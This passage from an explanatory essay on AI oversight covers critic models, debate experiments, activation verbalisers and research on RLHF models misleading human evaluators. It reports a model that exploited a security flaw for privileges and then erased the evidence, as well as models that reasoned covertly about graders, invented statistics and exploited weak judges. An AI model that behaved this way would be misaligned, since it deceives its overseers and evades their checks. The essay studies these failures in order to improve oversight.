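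The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so in only 6 per cent of cases. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

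A reviewer can check each of CriticGPT's comments against the quoted line and run the code. But unless she does the whole review herself, she has to trust that CriticGPT missed nothing in the lines it didn't comment on. Reviewers in the experiment added their own comments less often than they deleted CriticGPT's, so they may well have overlooked bugs that it missed. The experiment also used short programs, whereas a serious bug in a large system may depend on several files that each look correct.

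### A debate about a story the judge can't read

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped lies would be easier to expose than to defend, so the judge could find the right answer without knowing the subject.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds they wrote up to 900 words in total, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, an arrangement that researchers call *consultancy*. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent:

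| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One AI adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get at least 89 per cent of such questions right, and the human judges did almost as well. But these judges were not typical overseers, because the researchers trained 30 people, kept the best 21 and gave them weeks of practice.

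A judge can check that a quotation is real but not that it is representative, so she relies on the other debater to quote any passage that contradicts it. This sometimes fails. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by quoting the wrong passages.

Much of the benefit came from giving judges information about a story they couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks that hid nothing from the judge, such as mathematics and science questions. All the judges were AI models standing in for people. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On tasks with a hidden article, judges did best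 when they could read it themselves.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to normal use. On tasks without a hidden article, that answer was right 84 per cent of the time. Judges were about as likely to accept it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more wrong answers but also some right ones. Debate is therefore most useful where a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay.

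*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer at work is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in its description of consultancy. So people commonly use the arrangement that did worse in these experiments.

### Debates with newer models

The models in the 2024 experiments are long out of date. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and recruited 507 people for five experiments. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

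Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who saw a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those with a single adviser, a change that could easily be chance. This supports debate less strongly than it seems to, because the debate group started below the level of guessing. More than half of its gain would have appeared if everyone had tossed a coin for their second answer. The experiments averaged about a hundred people each, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the debate group's final score is 48 to 67 per cent. These judges had no special training and each saw only one debate, which may partly explain why they did so much worse than those in the 2024 study.

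Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0). Their best result for human judges came from combining several people's answers by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be chance. The title calls these judges weaker because they are weaker than the debater. But both knew far more about the topics than the human participants did, so they had less room to improve and more correct beliefs to lose.

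By contrast, an earlier experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that ordinary AI judges were about as accurate as human judges, who reached 70.1 per cent accuracy after reading debates about disputed factual claims. AI judges given human-like personas reached up to 78.5 per cent.

Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step, then gave the result to an AI judge. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by about 3 per cent. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two skilled opponents. But if the advisers agree on something false, the judge receives no argument against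 it.

None of these methods is likely to keep working unchanged as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate did best in that study, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Putting an internal state into words

Critics and debaters work from what a model has written. A third method works from its *activations*, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A person can't read these numbers. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns them into sentences. It consists of two models:

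1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation, h, and writes a short description, z.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain the information in that activation.

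Developers already use this method to examine models before release. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a security flaw to gain extra privileges, then removed the evidence. The verbaliser's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

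An overseer can check part of that account. She can confirm from the log that the model deleted the evidence, but the motive appears only in the verbaliser's text. She could look for other evidence of the motive, such as whether the model also cleans up when it has nothing to hide, but she can't compare that text with the numbers.

The training gives her limited reason to trust it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If the verbaliser always writes "a nurse in Paris" when the model is processing text about a doctor in Lyon, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the right numbers. The score will be excellent, but a human reader will believe the text was about a nurse.

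There is some evidence of this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple statistical classifiers working directly on the same activations were better at sorting them into categories. The descriptions were usually specific enough to identify an activation, but they left out or distorted some of what the activations contained.

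*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the inventors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, warned that nothing in the training forces a description to be faithful, but that users still treat the reconstruction score as their main test. Newer versions add training against unsupported claims. A verbaliser may need retraining when developers change the model it describes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) found that a verbaliser could be reused after light changes to the model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tested.

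For now, these descriptions are more useful for choosing which messages to read than for establishing what happened. An investigator with 70,000 messages could start with those whose descriptions mention concealment, but should look for evidence in the messages themselves before accusing any person or system of hiding something.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

All three methods give a human something persuasive to read, and training can make a text more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF on question-answering and programming, then asked people to judge the outputs. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes each and could consult the passage. For programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their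 own tests.

People approved more outputs after the training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, rose in all three versions of the experiment:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
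| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand could be fooled in the same way.

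But the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 87 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. A model trained this way had little chance to learn correct answers, so it could gain reward only by sounding right. When they repaired one version and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

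Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Their criticism mainly undermines the claim that ordinary training causes the problem. The original experiment still shows that people can miss the faults in such outputs. It may also be a fair model of a difficult kind of oversight, in which the person giving approval can't see the information that would settle the question.

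Better evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate study with real money, AI increased people's donations to charity by over three times as much as professional canvassers did.

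The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75 per cent.

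People could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was, since the share of its claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that it had lied or made things up. The persuasive effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but an overseer may approve an output minutes after reading the argument for it. The study concerned opinions about policy, not whether code works, so it doesn't measure how often AI could mislead an auditor. But the conversations resembled consultancy, since one persuader spoke and nobody argued the other side.

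### Making false claims cost something

Persuasiveness and accuracy separate when a false claim can win approval and the judge rarely catches it. Suppose a false claim gains g points of approval if the judge believes it and loses l points if she catches it, and let c be the chance that she catches it. Training on her approval then favours false claims if:

(1 − c) × g > c × l, which means c < g ÷ (g + l)

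If the penalty for getting caught is four times the gain from a successful false claim, the intermediary gains on average by making false claims as long as the judge catches fewer than one in five. Debate, quotations and spot checks are all ways to raise the share the judge catches.

An opponent can point out a falsehood that the judge would have missed. Khan and colleagues found the clearest evidence that this works. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The effect was smaller in the wider set of tasks that Kenton and colleagues tried. Carro and colleagues report that experiments in 2026 also trained models through debate. One reduced *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly) compared with training on ordinary AI feedback. Another raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also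 learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A program that verifies quotations makes invented evidence easy to catch but does not prevent selective quotation. It also needs a source that both sides accept. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a debater could make up another version of the story and the judge would have no way to tell.

How well spot checks work depends on how many claims there are. In Hackenburg's study, an AI persuader made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If four of those were false and an overseer checked five claims at random, she would miss all four 54 per cent of the time. Her checks must also be able to detect a false claim, which the students' tests of Wen's programs often could not do. A word limit may help as much as extra checking, because it leaves fewer claims to check and removes the persuader's advantage from making many claims.

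There is no clear way to check the answers to some questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods that split a hard task into smaller ones assume a person can judge each part correctly. But experts will probably disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment matters to a conclusion about safety.

### Compared with a human intermediary

The Dutch police intelligence officers and the nurses at Duke knew things that the model they interpreted did not. An AI intermediary may have the same gaps as the system it explains. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions in its study started from the same model, and both debaters in Carro's study were Claude Opus 4.5. If that model has learned something false about mirror life, the debater assigned to argue for the truth may not find the argument it needs. Running the same critic ten times doesn't give ten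 independent opinions. A critic from another developer might do better, although companies train their models on much of the same text, so the two models will probably share some mistakes.

AI is much faster than people, so CriticGPT can comment on every answer in a large collection, while people can review only a sample. But somebody still has to read the comments and reject the invented ones. If each critique takes ten minutes to check, 1,000 answers still need 167 hours of human work, though that is far less than 833. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring a particular human-AI combination as a whole, including its reliability, its cost and how much human attention it needs.

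Tests with known answers, like those that would suit passport offices, are also easier to run on an AI critic than on people. An organisation can test a critic overnight on 1,000 outputs with inserted faults and repeat the test after every update, whereas human reviewers would need months at fifty minutes per output. The test should include faults that the developer's own contractors didn't design, because a critic may do well only on the kinds of fault it was trained on.

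Responsibility is harder to assign when the intermediary is an AI. A manager could have asked a Dutch intelligence officer why he left out a prediction, and a hospital can discipline a nurse. An AI critic can produce a reason when asked, but that reason is another output to check, and nobody can punish the critic. If it misses a serious bug, the developer can say that a human reviewer approved the code, and the reviewer can reply that she had ten minutes and a tool her employer told her to use.

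The organisation that chose the critic and set the time limit should be responsible for those choices, and the reviewer should be responsible for ignoring a fault the critic showed her. To tell whose failure it was, an investigator would need a record of the critic's version, all its comments, which ones the reviewer rejected and how much time she had.
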